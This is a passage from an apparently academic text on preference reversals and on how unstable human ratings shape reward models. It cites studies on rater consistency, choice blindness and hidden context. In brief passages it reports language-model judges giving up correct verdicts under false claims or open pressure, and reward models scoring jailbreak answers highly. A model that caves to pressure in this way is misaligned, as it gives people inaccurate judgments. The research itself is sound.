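His bid of 400 points for Bet B is slightly too high, because the bet can't pay more than 400 and he could lose 100. Correcting it would lower his bid for the bet he chose and make the conflict a little worse. The rest is harder to call a mistake. He won't necessarily lose money either, because a money pump only works on someone who accepts every trade, and he can refuse the last one. But his answers rank the bets in two different ways, which is a problem for a friend who has to pick a bet for him or a developer who wants to turn his answers into a reward function, because both need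 a single ranking.

### Picking one procedure, or correcting the errors

The simplest solution is to always use one procedure. Economists tend to favor choice. The friend has good reason to do so here, because she has to choose between bets and the student has told her which one he would choose. By the same reasoning, someone selling the bets for him should go by his prices. Matching the question to the decision respects both of his answers and requires no theory about which is the real one.

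This works less well when one set of answers has to serve many different decisions, as in a reward model. The format closest to the decision can also distort it. For instance, Persson and colleagues thought that health officials who chose the safer treatment were neglecting costs they had weighed more sensibly when matching.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) consider two other reasons to give some answers more weight. One is simplicity, since people may understand a single choice between two options better than anything more complicated. But these simple choices can form a cycle, in which no option is preferred to all the others. The other reason is frequency, which favors whatever the person chooses most often. The result then depends on how one counts, because a questioner can always invent another version of the pricing question. A rarely used format may also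 be the one that people understand best.

One could correct the errors in a procedure instead of discarding all of it. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. Their choice to step out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, because they misunderstood what they were choosing. We can set that choice aside and rely on the ones they make when they are paying attention to the traffic. The student's bid of 400 for Bet B may be a similar case.

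The student's bids for Bet A are harder to correct. If he started from the large prize and adjusted too little, 550 is too high, but we can't say by how much without knowing what the bet is worth to him. Kahneman once compared errors in decision-making to errors in vision, such as overestimating distances in fog. A distance can be checked with a tape measure, but the obvious way to check the student's bid is to compare it with another of his answers.

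AI systems that infer preferences from behavior face a more general form of the same problem. A system could try to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but behavior alone doesn't determine both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that the same behavior fits both the theory that people pursue what they want with some mistakes and the theory that they systematically pursue what they least want. Favoring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably rule out the second theory, absurd as it is. A developer who wants to correct for bias therefore has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which is the point in dispute in the student's case.

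### Counting only what every procedure agrees on

Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal avoids saying which answer is the true one. They separate the options a person has, X, from what they call the ancillary condition, d. This is any feature of the situation that might affect the choice but shouldn't affect someone else's judgment of what is good for the person, such as the order of a list or a number mentioned beforehand. Write C(X, d) for whatever the person would choose from X under condition d. Then x ranks unambiguously above y, written x P* y, if

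y is not in C(X, d) for any X that contains both x and y, under any condition d.

In other words, the person never chooses y when x is available.

This ranking can't contain a cycle. Suppose it put x above y, y above z and z above x, and the person were offered all three. He couldn't choose any of them, because each ranks below another available option. But he has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. Also, if he would choose an option under even one condition that counts, nothing else on offer ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other ranking with this second property makes fewer comparisons.

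We can extend the idea to question formats by treating the format as an ancillary condition and a price as a kind of choice. This is reasonable under the BDM procedure, where the price someone names helps determine what she receives. Neither bet then ranks above the other for the student.

The average figures from the repeated experiment show roughly how much this leaves open. People's choices implied values of £6.55 for the long shot and £8.18 for the likely win, but the values they stated were £18.32 and £8.87. If someone had exactly these values, and each pound of cash added to a bet made it worth a pound more to her, adding about £1.65 to the long shot would put it ahead in both formats. Putting the likely win ahead in both would take about £9.50. With any smaller addition to either bet, her answers conflict and the criterion gives no ranking.

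Cailloux and Destercke describe a related method from decision analysis. Analysts start with all the models of a person's preferences that fit what she has said so far, and treat one option as necessarily better than another only if all those models rank it higher.

Requiring agreement across formats gives no guidance on pairs where a person's answers conflict, which are the pairs for which a criterion was needed. Adding a format can remove a comparison but never create one, so a single confusing question could eliminate a ranking that every sensible format supports. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion may decide very little when conflicts are severe, and they allow analysts to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people. But judging which formats to exclude requires the same kind of evidence about mistakes as correcting biases does. The criterion is most useful when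 conflicts are small, and Bernheim and Rangel show that its results approach those of standard theory as conflicts shrink.

### Letting the person settle it

Perhaps the person should decide which of their answers counts. Kahneman defended a version of this view in a 2015 email exchange that Sugden later published. He thought that people who give conflicting answers often have a sense of which one better expresses their "true self". His example was a theatergoer who has lost either her ticket or the same amount in cash, and has to decide whether to pay for a seat. Kahneman had observed informally that people who first considered the lost ticket and refused to buy another often changed their answer after considering the lost cash. Those who first considered the lost cash and decided to buy a ticket kept that decision after considering the lost ticket. Apparently both groups found the broader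 view of the loss more convincing.

He didn't think this always worked. When people saw that their answers about an epidemic had changed depending on whether the question was worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed truer to them.

Bernheim and Rangel object that a verdict on one's own answers is just one more answer. If the student says on reflection that his choice should count, he is answering a particular question in a particular conversation, and we could ask whether that conversation was the right place to decide. We could then ask the same about our answer to that, and so on without end. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that people differ over what makes a judgment considered. Many trust what they decide when calm and well informed, but others feel that their true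 preferences come out when they are emotional. Sugden doubts that people's ideas about their true selves depend any less on context than their other preferences do.

The regress is a weaker objection in practice than in principle. If someone gives the same verdict whichever answer she saw first, and whether she is talking to an economist or a friend, it is reasonable to act on that verdict. Verdicts in the lost-ticket problem pass part of this test, since people ended up buying the ticket in either order. Verdicts given under pressure, like those of the students whom an insistent experimenter talked out of their reversals, might not pass.

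None of this helps with the student who stands by both answers, since he isn't dumbfounded. His considered judgment is that he wants Bet B when choosing and values Bet A more when selling. Insisting that he must really prefer one of them would overrule the judgment that was supposed to settle which answer counts.

### Giving up preference as the final standard

Cases like the student's have led some people to look for a standard other than preference. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, writes that most proposals for dealing with people who don't fit standard theory equate welfare with well-being. The friend could then ask which bet would leave the student happier, but to find out she would probably have to ask him how he feels, and she would have to choose a format for that question too.

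In 2004 Sugden proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people have coherent preferences. By this standard, nobody needs to know which bet the student ranks higher, as long as he can play Bet B when he wants to play and sell Bet A when he wants to sell. The standard seems right for markets, where people can act for themselves. It is less useful to anyone who has to decide on another person's behalf, such as a ministry that can afford only one of two road-safety programs.

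Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preference as the target for AI systems. They think learning a reward function makes sense only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale. For other tasks, they want developers to align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and they want the people affected to negotiate and agree on those standards. A good financial adviser would point out the conflict to the student rather than try to calculate his hidden ranking of the bets. She would also ask him what he wants the money for and refuse to profit from his high price for Bet A.

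This is an appealing description of how to treat him, but we still need to find out what people prefer. A good adviser should serve her client's wishes, so if he asks her to pick a bet and leaves the room, she still has to decide between his two conflicting answers. If developers ask the public to help set the standards, they also have to choose a question format, and people who favor one rule for an assistant when they see two side by side might favor the other when they rate each alone.

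## How stable the judgments of people who rate AI answers are

Developers rarely ask anyone to judge the same AI answer twice, so they seldom know whether raters are as consistent as the student Lichtenstein interviewed, who chose Bet B every time she asked. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for near-repeats and argue that many recorded ratings may not express a preference at all.

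### Four things a rating can be

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their two sets of answers were often only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because someone had asked. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish it from three other kinds:

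| Category | What lies behind the rating | How to recognize it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion on the matter | The same item gets very different scores at different times, though it offers little to have a preference about | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot | The score changes when equivalent wording replaces the original | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
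| Measurement artifact | A misread answer or a misused scale | The score makes no sense for the content, or depends on the order of the options | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | The score holds up over time, across wordings and on related questions | Train on it |

An annotator can pass all these tests and still mislead a developer. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while judging different things. The tests also can't cleanly separate the first two categories, since people with no opinion and people who form a new one each time will both change their scores. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether the content gives anyone a reason to care.

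### Identical answers, different scores

Their first dataset is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated replies to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. But the replies were identical in only 65 of those 136 cases, and in only 44 were they also from the same model. People in PRISM see up to four models' replies to their opening prompt and may score two of them differently because they like one better, so the 19.9% isn't a rate of inconsistency.

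The 44 identical cases are more telling because their scores differed by 35 points on average, a large gap to attribute to an imprecise slider. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of them as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello". They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Four were artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words, when the same person gave it a 1 elsewhere. The last was a genuine but unsettled view about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

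We can't infer from these proportions how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 cases for their large score differences and left out everyone who gave the same reply similar scores. They also acknowledge that they assigned the categories by their own judgment. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, as we would expect when non-attitudes are defined by having nothing to prefer. Some of the repeats may also have been close together in time, because after the opening turn PRISM shows two replies sampled from the same model, and two replies to a "thank you" could easily be identical.

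### The same request in other words

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each person gave to seven pairs of similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). In four of the seven pairs, however, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt really was more harmful. For instance, asking what personal details a school records about its pupils is more invasive than asking how it records grades. These four pairs account for more than half of the 240 cases, and a careful rater should produce many of those differences.

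The other three pairs were the same request in different words, which is a fairer test. For these pairs, 70.8% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% differed by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% differed by more than 30.

| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Scores more than 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
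| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Ghafouri and colleagues treat all the large differences as effects of wording. This is plausible for the reactor prompts, because the average fell by 15 points and one person gave the first wording 100 and the second 0. The second wording asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which may sound more like an operator's ordinary goal. The average barely changed for the app prompts, so increases and decreases must have roughly cancelled out. Perhaps the wording pushed different people in opposite directions, but their ratings might have varied just as much if they had seen the same wording twice. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 16.7% is due to wording.

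### Do inconsistent raters change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent raters matter in practice by sorting the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme and across randomly chosen prompts, and called people inconsistent if the variation within themes was relatively high. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen raters in advance.

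They then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the results in their appendix suggest a lower figure. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, in which case filtering changed about 11% of verdicts. Any two halves of a hundred people would also disagree about some borderline prompts.

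These raters may not be inconsistent, either. Li and colleagues generated prompts at many levels of harm and chose mostly from the middle of the range. The measure may partly penalize careful reading, because a rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a 95 counts as more consistent than one who distinguishes a worried question from a dangerous one.

### Choice blindness

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when an experimenter replaces their choice with the option they turned down. Failing to notice is called choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had turned down. They caught 13% of the swaps as they happened.

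Wu had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed them one answer, told them it was the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, it was actually the answer they had rejected. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 182 (91%). One worker had picked an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which got basic facts about the planet wrong, this worker praised its accuracy.

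It is tempting to conclude that people who miss a swap had no preference in the first place, but their explanations suggest otherwise:

| What the explanation referred to | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 69 |
| Described the answer on the page | 42 |
| Too vague to tell | 71 |

Excluding vague explanations, people either objected or described the answer they had originally chosen in 87 of 129 cases, about two thirds. Someone who praised her original choice while a different answer was on the screen probably missed the swap because she hadn't read the screen, but she still remembered what she liked. Others may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since nine people who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

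The 42 explanations that praised the substituted answer are harder to reconcile with a firm preference, but people with a weak preference could still have written them if the two answers were about equally good. Wu also cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face carried the false preference into later choices, so telling people what they prefer may help create the preference.

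If a rater doesn't notice that the answer they chose has been swapped for the other one, that is only weak evidence that they had no preference. Nor does it mean the original label is wrong, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary data collection, and the dataset records what the rater first clicked.

Wu tried a similar trick on fifteen language models acting as judges. Each model compared two answers and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. All of them could have corrected the mistake by reading their earlier reasoning, which they still had access to. When Wu first asked for a verdict without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from 1.5% to 51.7%, while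 six models stayed near zero.

Open pressure worked much better. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched answers 91% of the time. Stronger models have since replaced most of the fifteen tested and may behave differently.

### Asking the same people again

Asking people again later is a more direct way to find out whether they have a preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people who had compared chatbot answers to their own questions. Three days later, they judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the participants repeated the kind of judgment that developers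 collect.

We can translate the 68% into an error rate. Suppose each person has a fixed preference and clicks on the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. Two clicks then agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − e)² + e².

This equals 0.68 when e is 0.2, so one label in five would be wrong. The estimate is probably a little high, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time, which would have counted as a change.

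Some judgments of AI answers are steadier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that people's judgments of how similar two answers were remained highly stable after a substantial delay, even with the answers in the opposite order. Different people agreed only modestly on how similar the answers were in meaning, so each person apparently applied a steady standard of their own.

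The formula above assumes that preferences stay fixed, but people can change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed 404 people who had passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They did so least when nearly everything favored one patient, and more when each patient had several advantages.

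Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session to see which facts about the patients mattered most to that person. The steadiest group, 147 people, came to rely more on whichever fact they considered most important. They could have been working out what they believed, or they could have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Another 153 people often changed both their answers and the weight they gave to different facts. Models trained on this group's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the steadiest group's.

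For the 153 people, the errors usually also became more frequent as time passed after training. Random slips would make a model equally wrong the next day and the next week, so some of these people's standards were apparently shifting. Averaging a person's answers is a sensible way to handle slips, but if she has changed her mind, the average mixes her current view with one she has given up. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't show why they changed.

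Broad views about AI may last longer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. They found that 92% agreed it still reflected their preferences. But people who accept an answer they rejected as their own choice might accept an old statement just as readily. Asking participants to write a new statement before seeing the old one would have been a harder test.

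### What wrong labels do to a reward model

If one label in five is wrong, how much harm does it do? Wu trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 comparisons after deliberately reversing some of the labels. The usual check on a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Wu also measured the reward signal, meaning the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Results for the smaller of two models were:

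| Labels reversed | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently than by a model trained on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The reward signal fell much faster than accuracy. It halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 33% for a model over twenty times as large.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this difference. If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the gap between their scores should be ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random, A wins only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 1.05. We should therefore expect random mistakes at this rate to roughly halve the gap, but that alone doesn't put any two answers in the wrong order.

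The changed rankings are a better reason for concern. They barely affect accuracy because many pairs that go from right to wrong are offset by others that go from wrong to right. Some rankings would change anyway, since two models trained on identical data from different random starting points also disagree on some pairs. But Wu found that wrong labels also made reward models worse at selecting answers. When a model picked the best of up to 64 candidates, its improvement over a random pick shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Even then, the model's scores for its picks kept rising as it chose from more candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

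The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two ways, choosing either the pairs with the widest score gaps or those with the narrowest. Reversing the clear cases left the signal largely intact, but reversing the close calls nearly destroyed it, and the smaller model then ranked 40% of test pairs differently. People are least steady on close calls, but their errors should do less damage than Wu's reversals. People who can't decide would get only about half of the close calls wrong, so a model would learn nothing about those pairs instead of learning the opposite of what people prefer.

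### Inattention, chance and the question

The Goldman Sachs prompts give a rough idea of how often raters make careless mistakes. Hardly anyone could find either question harmful, yet 5% of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart. If raters are equally careless about the other two requests, inattention accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the large differences there. Other evidence suggests that inattention isn't the main cause. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and Keswani and colleagues found slightly more instability among people who took longer to answer. However, attention checks mostly catch people who never read anything, and will miss someone who skims one answer in twenty.

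Chance probably explains the largest share of the changed answers. People change their answers most when the options are close, and on the app prompts they switched about equally often in each direction. Some changes that look like chance are probably real changes of mind, as in the kidney choices.

The effect of the question is harder to isolate in people. It shows up in the reactor prompts, but they are only one of three equivalent pairs. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, people both rated and ranked four models after talking to them, and the two methods agreed on the best model 69% of the time. The two tasks were so close together that changes of mind can't explain much of the disagreement, but ordinary slips could. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which rewording the instructions for annotators modestly reduced agreement, from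 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

Language models make the comparison easier because researchers can repeat a prompt exactly. Subasic and colleagues had five models judge the same answers several times with almost no randomness. Agreement was 0.89 when the instructions were identical, but fell to 0.4 or lower when they were worded differently in ways that people considered equivalent, so nearly all of the instability came from the wording. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge removes much of the random error, which would have averaged out over many ratings. But the judge adds errors that depend on the prompt, and more ratings with the same prompt won't remove them.

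## What a reward model learns when question formats disagree

When question formats disagree, each one biases the labels in a consistent direction, and pooling labels from different formats can change which answer the reward model scores higher. Random labeling mistakes shrink the gaps between scores but don't favor either answer.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A city is training an AI system to propose street designs, and it asks residents about two plans:

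| | Safety (0–10) | Convenience (0–10) | Value when choosing | Value when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Plan B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

When residents choose, they weight safety at 0.7 and convenience at 0.3, so plan A is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 and leads plan B by 1.3. When they match, they weight safety and convenience equally, and B leads by 0.5. The contingent weighting model describes this kind of shift. A resident asked for the convenience score that would make A equal to B would write 4, which is more than A's actual score of 3.

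Suppose residents' answers vary in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A then wins 1 / (1 + e^−1.3), or 78.6%, of the choices, but only 37.8% of the comparisons inferred from matching. If a share q of the data comes from choices, A's share of all wins is

0.786q + 0.378(1 − q).

This exceeds one half only if q is above about 30%, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled data ranks A first above that threshold and B first below it.

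| Share of data from choices | A's share of wins | Fitted score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8% | −0.50 |
| 20% | 45.9% | −0.16 |
| 50% | 58.2% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 78.6% | 1.30 |

The residents are the same in every row, and only the mix of questions differs. The city may have chosen that mix because it was the cheapest to collect. More data with the same mix doesn't help. If half the labels came from choices, B would come out ahead by luck about 4% of the time with 100 labels and almost never with 10,000. But if only 20% came from choices, 10,000 labels would make the city just as sure of B.

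### When the reward model leaves out the format

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) covers a general version of this problem. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples include who the annotator is and which instructions she received. Question format also fits the definition.

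When every pair of options comes up equally often and data are plentiful, Bradley–Terry scores provably rank the options by Borda count, an old voting rule. Here, an option's Borda count is its average probability of beating each of the others. With two plans, the one with more wins ranks higher, which gives the 30% threshold. With more plans, the threshold also depends on which other plans are on the list.

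Suppose a third of the city's labels come from choices, so that A beats B 51.4% of the time. The city then adds plan C, which scores 1 for safety and 10 for convenience. A beats C 73.9% of the time, and B beats C 78.7% of the time. B's average win rate is 63.7% and A's is 62.6%, so the fitted model ranks B first, even though A wins most of their direct comparisons. With C included, A ranks first only if at least about 36% of the data come from choices.

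Borda count also leaves out how strongly people prefer one option to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions assistant asks its users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. If most users are well off and would slightly prefer other content, the assistant learns to leave the grants out, even though a minority may need them to afford college. Ranking content by its average value to users would keep the grants in. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ordinary preference learning does rank options by average value when hidden context adds the same random variation to every option. Question formats violate that condition, because choice questions favor safe plans and matching questions favor convenient ones.

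To see what hidden context does in practice, they used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used for training | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy in predicting which answer people found more helpful |
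|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but was much more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the model trained on harmlessness. To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the model predict a range of scores for each answer. The answers themselves explained only 53% of the variation in scores on the pooled data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate sets, so the method can reveal that something is missing even if nobody recorded it. Ranking answers by the low end of their range cut the jailbreak rate from 25.1% to 13.4% and lowered accuracy by only two points. Ranking this cautiously makes sense for jailbreaks, since a harmful answer is usually worse than an unhelpful one. The city has no similar reason to prefer the plan that does less badly in its worse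 format.

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. When people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the ratings-trained model's picks won 39.2% of the time and the comparison-trained model's won 45.1%, against 33.9% for a random answer. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained model lost its advantage. Its picks improved on a random answer by 4.3 percentage points, and the ratings-trained model's by 5.0. The test had only 553 prompts, so the difference between 5.0 and 4.3 means little, and even the larger gap under comparisons could partly be luck. Still, a developer who trains and tests in the same format may overestimate how much the training helped.

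Methods that skip the separate reward model have the same problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the preference learned from pooled comparisons depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons, which model of the labels she assumed and what she trained the system to minimize, so it isn't a neutral human preference.

### When the assumed response process is wrong

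Every method of learning rewards from people assumes some response process, a rule by which their preferences produce their answers. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examined the assumption, made in nearly all recent work, that people comparing short clips of behavior favor the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards earned during the clip.

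One of their examples has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape costs some reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return, though most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond to regret, or how far a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results,

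regret = V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward obtainable from a given situation onwards. The first car has high regret because its clip ends in a situation with a very low V.

In a test of the regret and partial return models, 50 people learned what various events would cost or earn a delivery van, then made 1,812 comparisons between clips. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answers people gave, compared with 54% for the partial return model and 50% for a coin toss. The regret model described the answers better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

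The wrong assumption can matter even with unlimited data. Suppose a van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. If people judge by partial return, adding 2 points to every step doesn't change how they compare two equally long clips, because both returns rise by the same amount. But the van now gains a point per step, so its best strategy is never to arrive. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret can always distinguish reward functions that call for different behavior. Adding a constant to every score is harmless in a chatbot's reward model that scores whole answers, but it could matter for an AI agent that decides when its task is finished.

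When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from people's comparisons, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often than the partial return model with small datasets. Both models did well with larger ones. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without it. They also suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or how it turned out, depending on their training and the interface. If so, the right model of how people answer depends partly on how the developer asks.

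Other early work examined the damage done by wrong assumptions. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly treating people as noisily rational impaired reward learning far more than the differences between their actual biases did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes she saw both will infer that the distant reward isn't much better. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers mistakes about which answers were available. In the worst case, the learner mistakes the best available answer for the worst and updates towards the opposite of the true reward. A milder error could arise when annotators can't mark a tie and a developer interprets their reluctant choices as definite preferences.

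Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that tiny biases can produce arbitrarily large errors in the reward if someone designs them to do so. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. This is encouraging for small format effects, but in the city's example the format changes A's share of wins by 41 percentage points.

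Later work describes the limits more exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far people can depart from each standard model of behavior before the inferred reward becomes faulty. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) allows for several rewards that explain the same comparisons and examines what a developer can still guarantee. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives guarantees for feedback from several sources, provided their total deviation from an ideal source stays within a budget. Every label from a format with a constant bias adds to that total, and the developer still has to specify which format is ideal.

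### Would a richer noise model solve this?

The city's model may be too crude, but whether a better model of how people answer would remove the problem depends on what the city adds.

Giving each format its own error rate does not stop the ranking from depending on the mix of formats when their results are on opposite sides of 50%, as they are in the road-safety problem. If the city keeps a single set of scores, the best fit treats one format as informative and the other as coin tosses. The choice results are further from 50%, so the fit follows them unless matching answers greatly outnumber choices. The fitted model ranks A first if choices make up more than about 15% of the data, compared with 30% without separate error rates.

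The city does much better if it records the format and estimates separate weights for each. If w is the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on convenience, A's lead over B is

4w − 5(1 − w) = 9w − 5.

The choices then give a weight of 0.7 and the matching answers 0.5, whatever the mix. More data now makes both estimates more precise, and the model can predict how residents would answer in either format. The model also shows which rankings depend on the format. A beats B only if w is above 5/9 (about 0.56), which lies between the two estimates. A plan that scored 9 for safety and 6 for convenience would beat B at any weight above one third, so it would rank above B under both estimates.

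To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the plans, the city must ask about similar plans in both formats. If it used matching only for difficult cases, it couldn't tell whether the format or the plans had changed the answers. Existing datasets often lack the information needed to separate these effects. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) says they typically contain the prompt, the responses, which response the rater preferred and often the time.

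Several newer methods use richer information about feedback, but they address somewhat different problems. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) train reward models to take context as an input. They built a dataset of more than 20,000 paired examples in which changing the context reverses which answer is better. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They show that the error in the learned scores is at most the sum of the error from inferring the context wrongly and the error from misjudging what people prefer in that context. This approach works well for facts about the user, which still apply to the user's next question. But when the city's system picks a street plan, nobody is answering a choice or matching question, so there is no question format to enter as context.

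*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons. It assumes that each person has one reward function, so it can represent disagreement between people but not a conflict between one person's choices and their answers to matching questions.

Other researchers combine different types of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained separate reward models on six types, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, and averaged their scores. The combination matched the best single type for one simulated robot but did no better than the average type for another. All the feedback was simulated from one true reward, so the study didn't test what happens when people express different values in different formats. *MAVRL* (2026) also learns from several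 types of feedback at once and examines how they complement one another.

### Which weights are the person's own?

Even a perfect model of each format leaves the city with two weights and no way to tell from the answers which one, if either, reflects what residents value. Suppose a resident's own weight on safety is w, and each format shifts it by some amount. The data require that

w + shift from choosing = 0.7 and w + shift from matching = 0.5.

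These are two equations with three unknowns, so the data determine only the difference between the shifts. All of these explanations predict exactly the same answers:

| Her own weight on safety | Shift from choosing | Shift from matching | Better plan for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | A |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 | A |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | B |
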